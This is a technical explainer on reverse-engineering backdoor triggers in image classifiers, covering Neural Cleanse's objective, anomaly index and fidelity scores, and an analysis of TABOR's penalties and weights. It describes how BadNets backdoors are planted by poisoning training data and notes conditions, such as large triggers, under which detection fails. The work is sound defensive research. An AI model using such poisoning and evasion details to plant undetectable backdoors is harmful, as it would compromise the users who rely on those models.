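# Regularized objectives for reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in image classifiers, from TABOR onward

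## Trigger inversion and the Neural Cleanse objective (2019)

An image classifier has a backdoor when an attacker has trained it to assign every image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class they chose. The model classifies images without the trigger normally, so a user who downloads it and checks its accuracy doesn't notice the backdoor. The user usually has only the model and some clean images, not the training data.

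In trigger inversion, the user picks a class and uses gradient descent to find one pattern that makes the model assign many different clean images to that class. After doing this for every class, the user compares the patterns. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others is probably the attacker's target, and its pattern is a guess at the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gave the search the form from which most later work starts. Its objective often returns patterns that no attacker would have used, and researchers have been adding terms to it ever since. Trigger inversion is still in use. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government programme on detecting backdoored models, it is quite effective in settings that account for more than half of the programme's datasets, but it can perform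 poorly when the trigger resembles benign data.

### A white square on a traffic sign

Wang and colleagues (2019) put a backdoor in one of their test models using a method called BadNets. The training data came from GTSRB, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They picked one class at random as the target, stamped a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner of about a tenth of the training images, relabelled those images as the target class and trained the network as usual. The finished model classified 96.51% of clean test images correctly, slightly below the 96.83% of a model trained without the square. When they added the square to test images, the model assigned 97.40% of them to the target class, a percentage known as the attack success rate.

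A short formula covers this stamp and many others:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the stamped one, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern Δ is a colour image of the same size as x. The mask M has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, shared by the three colour channels. The pattern's colour replaces the image's where M is 1, mixes evenly with it where M is 0.5, and has no effect where M is 0. For the white square, M is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 on the other 1,008, and Δ is white on the sixteen.

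The earlier attacks used only zeros and ones in the mask, but the defender also needs the values in between. Gradient descent makes small changes that follow the slope of the loss, and a pixel that must be either fully in the mask or fully out of it has no slope to follow. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the published code for the search, computes each mask value as ½ + ½ tanh(θ), so the optimizer can move θ anywhere on the number line while the mask value stays between 0 and 1. Nothing in this construction drives the value towards 0 or 1, which causes problems later.

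### The objective and its moving weight

For a class y that may or may not be the attacker's, Neural Cleanse minimizes, over M and Δ,

average over clean images x of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · ‖M‖₁

The first part is the classification loss, where f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped image and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to class y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The second part is the size penalty, where ‖M‖₁, the L1 norm of the mask, is the sum of all the mask's values, and λ sets how much that sum counts.

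Neural Cleanse penalizes trigger size because it treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. In a clean model, it should take a large change to turn stop signs, yield signs and speed limit signs all into one chosen class. In a backdoored model, a change the size of the true trigger is enough for the target class. Wang and colleagues write this as two inequalities. The smallest change that sends every image to the target class is at most as large as the true trigger, and it is much smaller than the smallest change that does the same for any other class. The first inequality holds almost by definition, provided the trigger works on images from every class. The second is an empirical assumption, and most of the problems later found with the method come from cases where it fails.

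If λ is too low, the mask grows too large, and if it is too high, the loss is lowest for an empty mask, which changes no classifications. The search therefore adjusts λ as it runs, to keep attack success above 99%. In Wang's code λ begins at zero, so the optimizer can first find a working trigger of any size. After ten consecutive steps with at least 99% success, the code sets λ to a preset positive value. From then on, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten consecutive steps at or above 99%, and divides it by 1.5 to the power 1.5, about 1.84, after ten consecutive steps below. The penalty therefore loosens faster than it tightens. (A comment in the file gives the divisor as the square root of 1.5, but the code uses 1.84.) The code returns the smallest mask that reached 99%, or the last mask if none did.

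In effect, the method looks for the smallest mask that moves 99% of the images to the target class, and λ is only a means of finding it. Wang and colleagues found detection insensitive to the exact percentage. But because every class is held to the same success rate, that rate can't show which class has the backdoor, and all the evidence has to come from the mask. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports nearly equal success rates across classes on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Over four kinds of attack, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the backdoored class succeeded on 99.3% to 99.5% of images, and the other classes came within about 0.6 of a percentage point of that.

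Some later studies use the name Neural Cleanse but drop the schedule for λ. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), an evaluation of backdoor defences on compressed models, fixes λ at 0.01 for 1,000 steps per class. With λ fixed, triggers with equal norms may differ quite a lot in strength between classes, so the study does not strictly evaluate the original method.

### The anomaly index

Once the search has run for all classes, there is one norm per class, and the question is whether any of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues take the median of the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median, then the median of those distances. This last number is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

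|norm of the class − median norm| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed data, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1.4826 is one divided by that, so the index is roughly a number of standard deviations. Medians work better than means here because one extreme class hardly changes them. The scan flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median. If the median is 64 and the MAD is 9, a class with a norm of 16 has an index of 48 / 13.3, or 3.6, so the scan flags it. A class with a norm of 40 passes because its index is only 1.8.

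The original test used six backdoored models. Four had BadNets backdoors: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB, and two face-recognition models, YouTube Face with 1,283 people and PubFig with 65. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognize 2,622 faces and came from the researchers who introduced Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2, so the test correctly identified whether each model had a backdoor.

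The scan was less accurate at identifying the target class. It flagged the true target in every model, but it also flagged 23 classes without a backdoor on YouTube Face and one on Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues answer that inputs are easier to push into these classes than into the rest, so the warning has some use, and that patching them reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point. A version of the scan that needed less computation ran the full search only for the 100 most suspicious YouTube Face classes and 100 random ones, and it flagged nine wrong classes instead of 23. The number of wrong classes evidently depends a good deal on which classes are used to compute the median.

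The threshold of 2 also has a weak statistical basis. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall below the cutoff by chance, or about 29 of the 1,283 classes in the clean YouTube Face model, but none did. The norms cannot be negative and their distribution is skewed, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the "more than 95% probability" they attach to an index above 2 is a rule of thumb.

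Neural Cleanse tested only six models, and in five of them the trigger was a square in the bottom right corner. Detection also worked for squares of random colours on all four BadNets tasks, and for triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB, but it failed when the trigger was too large. As the white square on GTSRB grew, so did the norm for the target class, and beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, that norm could no longer be distinguished from those of the other classes. The limit was about 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face, where the many classes lie further apart and an ordinary class needs a larger mask.

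### How close the restored trigger comes

A scan can identify the correct target class and still recover the wrong trigger. Wang and colleagues report the mask norms of the true and recovered triggers for all six models, and the last column here gives the ratio of the recovered norm to the true one.

| Model | True trigger | Restored trigger | Restored / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
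| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

In the four BadNets models, the restored trigger appeared in the same place as the original. Neural Cleanse describes the one for PubFig as "slightly smaller" than the original, which understates the difference, since its mask has less than a third of the norm. In the two Trojan Attack models, the restored trigger appeared in a different place and looked different.

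Neural Cleanse offers two explanations for why the reversed trigger differs from the original. Training may not have taught the model the exact shape and colour of the square, so the pattern that works best on the finished network is not the one the attacker used. The size penalty also applies to every pixel, so the optimizer removes any pixel that the backdoor doesn't need. These explanations are hard to separate from the norms alone. A better penalty might help if the current one is removing parts of the trigger, but no objective that uses only the model can recover the exact square if the model never learned it. For the Trojan Attack models, Neural Cleanse adds that tampering with specific neurons also disturbs others, which lets a wide range of patterns activate the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest of these.

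The mismatch matters for repair. On Trojan Square, Wang and colleagues used the restored trigger to find the neurons behind the backdoor and removed 30% of the neurons in that layer. The restored trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, while the true trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. (Retraining the model on images stamped with the restored trigger did better, and brought the true trigger down to 3.7%.)

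Comparing pictures by eye does not go far, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, the first major revision of the objective, introduced three measures of trigger fidelity. Write M for the restored mask and M* for the true one. Then

precision = ‖M ⊙ M*‖₁ / ‖M‖₁

recall = ‖M ⊙ M*‖₁ / ‖M*‖₁

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the restored mask that lies on the true trigger, and recall is the share of the true trigger that the restored mask covers. F1 is their harmonic mean and is high only if both are high. These scores can be a little misleading when masks are fractional. If the true trigger is the sixteen-pixel square and the restored mask covers exactly those pixels with a value of 0.5 at each, the overlap and the restored norm are both 8, so precision is 1. The true norm is 16, so recall is only 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A full-strength mask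 over eight of the sixteen pixels gets the same scores, even though it misses half of the trigger's shape.

These definitions limit the scores the 2019 results can achieve. When the true mask consists of zeros and ones, its overlap with the restored mask cannot exceed the restored mask's norm, so recall cannot exceed the ratio in the last column of the table. For PubFig, recall is therefore at most 0.30, and F1 is at most 0.46 even with perfect precision. For Trojan Square, F1 is at most 0.16, and the real value must be lower because the restored trigger was in the wrong place.

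The three measures do not depend on colour, because Δ appears in none of their formulas. A restored trigger with the right shape but entirely the wrong colours would still score 1 on all three. Wang and colleagues noticed that, on colour images, their restored triggers contained many pixels that were not white.

### What the L1 norm leaves out

The L1 norm is a plain sum, so very different masks can have the same norm. A hundred pixels at 0.1 and ten pixels at 1 both give 10. The first mask covers about a tenth of a 32 × 32 image and moves each pixel there a tenth of the way towards the pattern's colour. The second is a small solid patch, such as an attacker might print on a sticker. If the faint mask lowers the classification loss even slightly more than the patch does, it has the better objective value. Wang's code offers the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as an alternative,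 but this favours the faint mask even more, giving it a norm of 1 against about 3.2 for the patch. Later methods push mask values towards 0 or 1, or remove the mask altogether, as *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) does.

The sum also doesn't depend on where the masked pixels are. Sixteen pixels in a block and sixteen scattered over the image both give a sum of 16. A real trigger is usually one connected region, but nothing in the objective favors connected masks. The penalty doesn't depend on what the mask covers either. A patch in an empty corner gets the same penalty as a patch over the number on a speed-limit sign, though the second may work largely by hiding the evidence for the correct class. Guo and colleagues based their list of bad triggers on failures like these.

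Neural Cleanse also uses the L1 norm as the score in its anomaly index. The outlier test considers nothing else, so it can wrongly flag an innocent class if the search returns a faint or scattered pattern whose norm happens to be low. Guo and colleagues complain that the L1 norm gives the test "extremely poor distinguishability". They added further terms to it in the objective and replaced it as the score.

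### Low loss without a backdoor

These problems matter more because the search also succeeds on classes that have no backdoor. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the non-convex loss of a deep network, which has many separate valleys, so the optimizer will settle in some local minimum for any class. This explains why the optimizer settles but not why the loss there is low, since a local minimum can still have a high loss.

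Every class that the model can recognize has at least one trigger, even if nobody planted one. Suppose the mask is 1 everywhere and Δ is a clear photograph of a stop sign. Every stamped image is then that photograph, so the model classifies them all as stop signs and the classification loss is close to zero. The mask norm is 1,024, the largest possible for a 32 × 32 image, but the size penalty can often shrink the trigger a long way before success drops below 99%, because a classifier does not need the whole sign. A patch of red with part of a letter may be enough to outweigh the rest of the picture. Such a pattern is a natural trigger, and the objective does not distinguish it from a planted one.

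*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) shows how small natural triggers can get. It ran the Neural Cleanse search on ten-class models backdoored with Narcissus, an attack that leaves all training labels correct. For every class, including those without a backdoor, the search found a trigger of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024 with a success rate of about 96%. When the classes were ranked from smallest mask to largest, the true target class came sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.

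## TABOR's four penalties (August 2019)

TABOR keeps the Neural Cleanse search but changes the objective it minimizes. It still stamps images with a mask M and a pattern Δ, as do most later inversion methods, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. In the original version, TABOR-2019, Guo and colleagues replace the single size penalty with four penalties, R1 to R4. Only R1 of these four remains in the objective of the revised version, TABOR-2020.

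The four penalties are meant to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Guo and colleagues exclude natural triggers because, they argue, ordinary defensive training can remove most of them, and because these triggers work less reliably in the real world. If the search returns a natural trigger, that therefore counts as an error, even if the trigger makes the classifier assign images to the target class.

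### What the bad triggers looked like

Guo and colleagues trained two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one with a backdoor, and examined the patterns that trigger inversion produced for each. Any pattern from the clean model was a false alarm. A pattern from the backdoored model was wrong if it belonged to a class other than the target or hardly overlapped the true trigger.

1. Many of the wrong triggers were either very large or scattered over the image in small specks. The large ones typically did not overlap the true trigger.
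2. Some wrong triggers were compact and of a reasonable size, so they looked planted, but they covered the key object in the picture, the sign itself.
3. The trigger restored for the true target class lay over the true trigger but was larger, with surplus pixels around it.

The first two observations concern detection, because such patterns can make a class that no backdoor targets look like a target. The third concerns only how closely the recovered trigger matches the real one, since the scan has already found the right class.

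This is a thin basis for a general method, because it comes from two models on one dataset and Guo and colleagues give no counts. It's also unclear which objective produced the triggers. The formula they cite for this experiment contains the classification loss but no size penalty. If they ran it as written, one would expect large triggers. They also report that only some of the images stamped with a wrong trigger were misclassified, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on 99% of stamped images.

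The third observation doesn't hold in general either. In all six of the original Neural Cleanse models, the restored mask had a smaller norm than the true one. Guo and colleagues' later experiments gave mixed results. For Neural Cleanse on their twenty backdoored GTSRB models, the ratio of the restored mask's norm to the true mask's norm (recall divided by precision) ranges from 0.2 to about 4 and is above 1 in only six models. A faint mask can cover too many pixels and still have a low norm, so some of the other fourteen may also have had surplus pixels. But a method that mainly trims would have worsened the low recall in many of these models.

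### R1: an elastic net on the mask and on the hidden part of the pattern

R1 is the answer to oversized triggers:

R1 = λ₁ · E(M) + λ₂ · E(Δ′), with E(v) = ‖v‖₁ + ‖v‖₂ and Δ′ = (1 − M) ⊙ Δ

E is the elastic net, a penalty from regression that adds the L2 norm to the L1 norm. Δ′ is the pattern outside the mask. Guo and colleagues say the term is meant to limit the number of non-zero elements in M.

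The elastic net is poorly suited to that purpose. The slope of E(M) with respect to one mask value m is 1 + m/‖M‖₂. The 1 comes from the L1 norm and is the same for every pixel. The rest comes from the L2 norm and grows with m, so it pulls hardest on the strongest pixels and has almost no effect on faint ones. Take again the two masks with an L1 norm of 10, a hundred pixels at 0.1 and ten pixels at 1. Their elastic nets are 11 and about 13.2. The mask with ten times as many non-zero pixels gets the lower penalty. (The usual elastic net squares the L2 norm, which would widen the gap to 11 against 20.)

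In the 2020 version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wang and colleagues defend the elastic net on the grounds that it gives sparser results than the L1 norm alone when the input has many dimensions. The formula doesn't support this for masks. A mask becomes sparse when the penalty keeps pushing pixels until they reach zero, and only the L1 norm does this, because the slope of the L2 norm fades as m approaches zero. The L2 norm can weaken strong pixels, but this is usually unwanted because the triggers in these experiments are solid.

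The second half of R1 penalizes Δ′, the part of the pattern that the mask hides. Δ′ does not appear in the stamped image, which depends on the pattern only through M ⊙ Δ. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, the optimizer can bring Δ′ to zero by making Δ black everywhere outside the mask. This changes neither the stamped images nor the restored trigger, so the term only cleans up the picture of Δ.

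With fractional masks the λ₂ term does have an effect, but it pushes mask values up wherever the pattern is bright, although it was meant to keep triggers small. Suppose a mask value is 0.5 and the pattern there is white, with 1 in each colour channel. Each channel of Δ′ is then 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If the mask value rises to 0.6, the total falls to 1.2, which lowers the penalty. Whether this outweighs the penalty on the mask itself depends on the weights. On GTSRB, where λ₂ is ten times λ₁, the step from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the weighted L1 penalty on the pattern by 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ and raises the one on the mask by 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is thirty times smaller. Including the L2 norms doesn't change the direction of the net effect.

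This could be an unintended benefit, because a bright pixel at half strength either fades to black or becomes solid, and the true trigger's pixels are solid. But the effect depends on colour. If the pattern at a pixel is black, Δ′ is zero there whatever the mask value, so the λ₂ term has no effect. On ImageNet, λ₁ is a hundred times λ₂, and the ordinary size penalty outweighs the λ₂ term at every pixel.

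### R2: squared differences between neighbours

R2 is a smoothness penalty against scattered triggers:

R2 = λ₃ · s(M) + λ₄ · s(Δ′)

s(M) = Σ (Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)²

The sums run over all pairs of pixels that share a side, first the horizontal pairs and then the vertical ones. If every mask value is 0 or 1, a pair contributes 1 when exactly one of its pixels is in the mask, and 0 otherwise. s(M) is then the length of the mask's outline, counted in pixel sides.

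A solid 3 × 3 block away from the border of an 8 × 8 grid has three exposed pixel sides along each of its four edges, so s(M) is 12. Nine isolated pixels have four exposed sides each, so s(M) is 36. Both masks have an L1 norm of 9, so Neural Cleanse penalizes them equally, while s(M) correctly gives the block the lower penalty. The other masks in this table show the consequences of penalizing exposed sides.

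| Mask on an 8 × 8 grid | L1 norm | s(M) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine isolated pixels at 1 | 9 | 36 |
| L-shaped line of nine pixels at 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Two separate clumps of four and five pixels at 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Solid 3 × 3 block at 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 × 6 block at 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 × 3 block at 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| All 64 pixels at about 0.14 | 9 | 0 |

Halving the strength of the 3 × 3 block cuts its score from 12 to 3, because squaring turns a difference of 0.5 into 0.25. This also halves the block's L1 norm, but the 3 × 6 block at half strength has the full norm of 9 and still scores only 4.5. In the extreme case, a faint, uniform mask over the whole image has no differences between neighbours and therefore no penalty, although it is the least like a planted trigger of all the masks in the table.

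For a pixel away from the border, the slope of s is 8 times the difference between the pixel's value and the average of its four neighbours. Gradient descent on s therefore moves every pixel towards the average of its neighbours. An isolated pixel at 1 has a slope of 8 and each of its neighbours has a slope of −2, so a small step lowers the pixel and raises each of its four neighbours by a quarter as much. The sum of the mask stays the same, so R2 on its own blurs specks rather than deleting them.

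Edges blur for the same reason. If the mask goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, the penalty is 1 for each row of pixels the edge crosses. It falls to 0.5 with two steps of 0.5, and to 0.25 with four steps of 0.25. A smoothness penalty that used absolute differences would be 1 in all three cases, so it wouldn't favour a soft edge over a sharp one, but it would still be zero for the even veil.

R1 doesn't correct this bias. Its L1 norm is the same for the block and the veil, and its L2 norm is lower for the veil (about 1.1, compared with 3 for the block). Only the classification loss can counter the bias, and it does so only if the faint pattern works less well. A model that has learned a solid white square may well respond poorly to a faint version, in which case the loss will keep the mask from fading and spreading. A clean class has no such square, so R2 may make its natural triggers fainter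 and wider.

The penalty also measures the length of a trigger's outline, not whether its pixels are connected, so the two clumps in the table score 18 while the single connected line scores 20. It only compares neighboring pixels, so edges along the image border add nothing, and the 3 × 3 block scores 6 instead of 12 if it sits exactly in a corner. Guo and colleagues assume corner triggers, so the lower score helps in their setting, though they don't mention it.

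Making the pattern black outside the mask reduces both s(Δ′) and the λ₂ term of R1 to zero, again without changing any stamped image.

### R3: the picture without the trigger

For triggers that cover the key object, a penalty on the shape of the mask is no help, since the shape looks fine. R3 uses the classifier instead:

R3 = λ₅ · ℓ(f(x ⊙ (1 − M)), yₓ)

Here yₓ is the true class of x, and x ⊙ (1 − M) is the image with the masked area set to zero, or blanked out. The loss is low if the model still recognizes the image without that area. (The paper calls ℓ a measure of similarity, but the formula makes sense only if ℓ is a loss, low when the prediction is right.)

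If the mask covers the number on a speed-limit sign, the blanked image shows an empty red ring. The model might then give the true class a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. If the mask covers a corner of the image, the whole sign is visible, and the probability might be 0.97, for a loss of 0.03. The gradient of R3 lowers the mask on pixels that the true-class prediction depends on and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, such as on the background.

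R3 works if planted triggers never cover anything important, an assumption that Guo and colleagues include in their problem statement. They consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image, because a trigger in the middle would be more likely to hide something important, such as the number on a speed sign, and so change what a human sees. This is a reasonable guess about attackers who want to go unnoticed in the training data. But the paper's opening example is a stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 60 mph limit because of a sticky note on it. The note moves with the sign through the camera's field of view and will rarely be in the corner of the frame. If it hides some of the lettering, R3 penalizes the true trigger.

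R3 has a stranger problem with dark triggers. Guo and colleagues used white squares on GTSRB and black squares on ImageNet. If zero means black, then Δ is zero for a black trigger, and the stamped image reduces to (1 − M) ⊙ x. That is exactly the blanked image in R3. The main loss is low when the model assigns this picture to the target class, while R3 is low when the model assigns the same picture to its true class. When the search finds the attacker's black square, the backdoor works and R3 is high. (Some networks subtract an average colour from their input, so that zero is a shade of grey. The conflict then arises for triggers of that grey.)

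Even with a white trigger, R3 depends on the model's output for an image with a region blacked out. The classifier was trained on photographs, which didn't directly constrain its output on such images. A small black region in a corner probably does little harm. A larger one may lower the true-class probability because black rectangles are unfamiliar, not because the hidden pixels were important, and R3 penalizes the drop the same way in either case. The term also requires a correct label for every clean image and a second pass through the network for each one, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

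### R4: the trigger without the picture

Guo and colleagues derived R4 from methods that explain a classifier's decision by finding the pixels responsible for it. One such method looks for a mask M₁ of zeros and ones that minimizes

ℓ(f(x ⊙ M₁), y)

where y is the class that the model gave to x. If a few pixels are enough to get the same answer, they are the explanation. As the paper prints it, the formula contains nothing that keeps M₁ small, so a mask of all ones, which keeps the entire image, already does well. The 2020 version adds an elastic net on M₁ that supplies the missing pressure.

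Guo and colleagues first describe a way to trim a restored trigger after the search. They would stamp the trigger on clean images, use an explanation method to find the important pixels in each stamped image, and keep the pixels that are important in a majority of the images. If the backdoor causes the misclassification, this should remove the surplus pixels. Running a separate explanation for each image is slow, so they build the idea into the objective instead.

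They start from the explanation loss for a stamped image x′ and the class y under test:

ℓ(f(x′ ⊙ M₁), y)

Writing out x′ gives

x′ ⊙ M₁ = x ⊙ (1 − M) ⊙ M₁ + M ⊙ Δ ⊙ M₁

The trigger should be the explanation, so they set M₁ equal to M:

x′ ⊙ M = x ⊙ (1 − M) ⊙ M + M ⊙ M ⊙ Δ

If every mask value is 0 or 1, then (1 − M) ⊙ M is zero everywhere and M ⊙ M is just M. The clean image drops out, and what remains is

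R4 = λ₆ · ℓ(f(M ⊙ Δ), y)

This is the loss for the tested class when the model sees the restored trigger alone on a black background.

The simplification holds only for binary masks. Guo and colleagues say that the elements of M are designed to be 0 or 1, but gradient descent also needs the values in between. At a mask value of 0.5, the full expression is a quarter of the clean image plus a quarter of the pattern, whereas R4 uses half of the pattern and none of the image. So for faint masks, R4 tests a stronger trigger than the full expression does, and on an easier background.

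A more serious gap is that R4 was motivated by surplus pixels in the restored trigger but does not penalize them. If the trigger alone is already classified as the tested class, adding a few useless pixels doesn't change the loss. If the extra pixels look a little like the tested class, the loss goes down. Explanation methods remove surplus pixels because they look for a minimal mask, but setting M₁ equal to M eliminates the separate mask that could have been smaller, so any trimming has to come from R1.

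R4 is useful in one way, because it penalizes patterns that don't work without the picture underneath. A pattern that produces the target class only by hiding the sign, or by combining with edges that most traffic signs share, would score badly. A planted trigger might pass, since the model was trained to assign the target class to any kind of picture that contained the square.

But R4 can favour natural triggers, made of real object features, which the penalties were supposed to keep out. If the trigger is a full-size photograph of a stop sign, R4 for the stop-sign class is close to zero. A white 8 × 8 square in a black 32 × 32 image may or may not give the target class, since a backdoored model has never seen such an image in training. In principle R3 counteracts this, because the full-size photograph blanks out the entire clean image, but R4's weight, λ₆, is ten thousand times R3's weight,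 λ₅.

The black background also gives classes different starting points. The network assigns some class the highest probability on an all-black image. For that class, R4 is low even with an empty mask, while for other classes the trigger has to change the network's prediction. A scan compares classes with one another, so this difference can affect the outcome even though it has nothing to do with backdoors.

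With a black trigger, R4 loses sight of the mask altogether, because M ⊙ Δ is then the same black image for every M. Its gradient can still change the colour of the pattern, and it will push that colour away from black if any other colour raises the probability of the tested class. On the ImageNet models with black squares, R4 therefore works against the true colour. (Later methods use other tests to separate planted triggers from class features.)

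### The six weights

Put together, and written as an average over clean images, TABOR-2019 minimizes

average of [ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ₅ · ℓ(f(x ⊙ (1 − M)), yₓ)] + λ₁E(M) + λ₂E(Δ′) + λ₃s(M) + λ₄s(Δ′) + λ₆ · ℓ(f(M ⊙ Δ), y)

Guo and colleagues minimized this objective with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, for 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The next table lists their six weights for GTSRB and for ImageNet. They also used the ImageNet weights for the face dataset LFW. On ImageNet and LFW, they replaced the elastic net on Δ′ with a plain L1 norm.

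The paper prints the weights in the form "1 × e⁻⁶", which taken literally is about 0.0025, but e⁻⁶ more likely means 10⁻⁶. Trojanvision's *model_inspection*, the documentation for a software library that reimplements TABOR, lists defaults that match the GTSRB weights read this way, except for the fifth.

For scale, the table also lists how much each term adds to the objective for a solid square trigger away from the border, with a pattern that is black outside the mask. The R3 and R4 values are for a loss of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37.

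| Weight | Multiplies | GTSRB weight | 8 × 8 trigger | ImageNet weight | 60 × 60 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ (R1) | E(M) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000072 | 10⁻³ | 3.66 |
| λ₂ (R1) | E(Δ′) | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| λ₃ (R2) | s(M) | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000032 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00024 |
| λ₄ (R2) | s(Δ′) | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| λ₅ (R3) | True-class loss, masked area blanked | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 |
| λ₆ (R4) | Tested-class loss, trigger alone | 10⁻² | 0.01 | 10⁻² | 0.01 |

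The amounts in the two columns show that the objectives are quite different. On GTSRB, R4 is more than a hundred times larger than everything else combined, and the size penalty is tiny. On ImageNet, the size penalty is much larger than the rest. Its value of 3.66 equals the classification loss of a trigger that gives the tested class a probability of under 3%. R3 is negligible on both datasets, so its conflict with black triggers at least did little damage.

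Guo and colleagues adjust these weights as they search for a trigger. They start with low weights, find a trigger, stamp it on clean images and measure the attack success rate. If the rate reaches a threshold φ, they multiply all six weights by a factor m; otherwise, they divide them by m. They repeat this until the value of each penalty changes by less than a small amount ε from one round to the next. Their list of settings doesn't include values for φ, m or ε.

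The rule resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, which has only one weight to adjust. TABOR's six weights rise and fall together, so the rule never changes the ratios between them, and those ratios decide which of the working triggers has the lowest penalty. A search that ends at the required success rate has found a low value of a fixed mixture of size, outline, blanked-image loss and trigger-alone loss, and the rule can't correct that mixture if it is wrong.

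On GTSRB, for example, the smoothness penalty R2 differs by 24 units of s(M) between nine pixels in a solid block and nine isolated pixels, or 0.0000024 at the starting weight. A drop in the tested class's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 adds about 0.01 to the loss, some four thousand times as much. For R2 to match this, the rule would have to multiply the weights by about four thousand, which would put λ₆ above 40. R4 would then outweigh the main classification loss forty to one, so the search would put far more weight on how the trigger performs on a black background than on real photographs.

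Guo and colleagues tested how much the starting weights matter on one GTSRB model with an 8 × 8 white square. They tried two values for each weight, a hundred times apart, in all 64 combinations, and report almost no effect on detection. This makes the weights easier to choose, although both values they tried for λ₁ are larger than the 10⁻⁶ they used in their main GTSRB experiments. But the ratio of λ₆ to λ₃ varies from 10 to 100,000 over these combinations, and if that barely affects detection, the particular penalties can't have contributed much to it on this model. They never ran the search with one penalty removed, which would have shown directly whether that penalty mattered.

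The setting is also inconsistent with the use of Adam. Guo and colleagues assume that the user sees only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so that the method would also work on a model behind a commercial interface. But Adam needs the slope of the loss with respect to every mask value, and computing that slope directly requires the network's weights. One can estimate slopes from outputs alone by making many queries, but TABOR-2019 includes no such procedure.

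The fifth weight in trojanvision's listed defaults is 0. Judging by its position, this weight is λ₅, so running the library's TABOR with its default settings leaves out R3.

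## What TABOR gained, and what its authors removed (2019 to 2020)

TABOR's restored triggers overlap the true ones much better than those of Neural Cleanse, and in its authors' own experiments it identified the infected class in every backdoored model. But much of the improvement in detection came from a new score for the outlier test rather than from the penalties. By November 2020 Guo and colleagues had removed two of the four penalties and turned a third into a separate step.

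### Trigger fidelity in forty models

Guo and colleagues tested TABOR-2019 on twenty GTSRB models and twenty ImageNet models, all backdoored with BadNets. The ImageNet models sorted photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into 50 classes. On each dataset, ten triggers were squares in the top left or bottom right corner, and ten were Firefox logos in the top right or bottom left. Each combination of shape and corner came in five sizes, from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels on GTSRB and from 20 × 20 to 100 × 100 on ImageNet.

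The experiment never placed squares and logos in the same corner, so it can't separate the effect of shape from that of position. The squares were white on GTSRB and black on ImageNet, which also makes it hard to support the paper's remark that both methods are fairly robust to colour.

These are averages over the twenty models on each dataset, calculated from the published rows. A row with no overlap counts as zero, and the Neural Cleanse F1 average for ImageNet uses a corrected value for a misprint discussed below.

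| | GTSRB, Neural Cleanse | GTSRB, TABOR | ImageNet, Neural Cleanse | ImageNet, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

On GTSRB, TABOR mostly improves precision, so its masks contain far fewer pixels outside the true trigger. On ImageNet, recall also rises about sevenfold, from a very low level. Results vary widely between models, as a few of the forty rows show. Each cell gives the Neural Cleanse value, then the TABOR value.

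| True trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 6 × 6 square, bottom right | 0.186 → 0.870 | 0.750 → 0.972 | 0.298 → 0.918 |
| GTSRB, 14 × 14 square, top left | 0.561 → 0.816 | 0.281 → 0.980 | 0.374 → 0.890 |
| GTSRB, 8 × 8 logo, top right | 0.448 → 1.000 | 0.732 → 0.285 | 0.556 → 0.443 |
| ImageNet, 60 × 60 square, top left | 0.670 → 0.997 | 0.043 → 0.932 | 0.080 → 0.963 |
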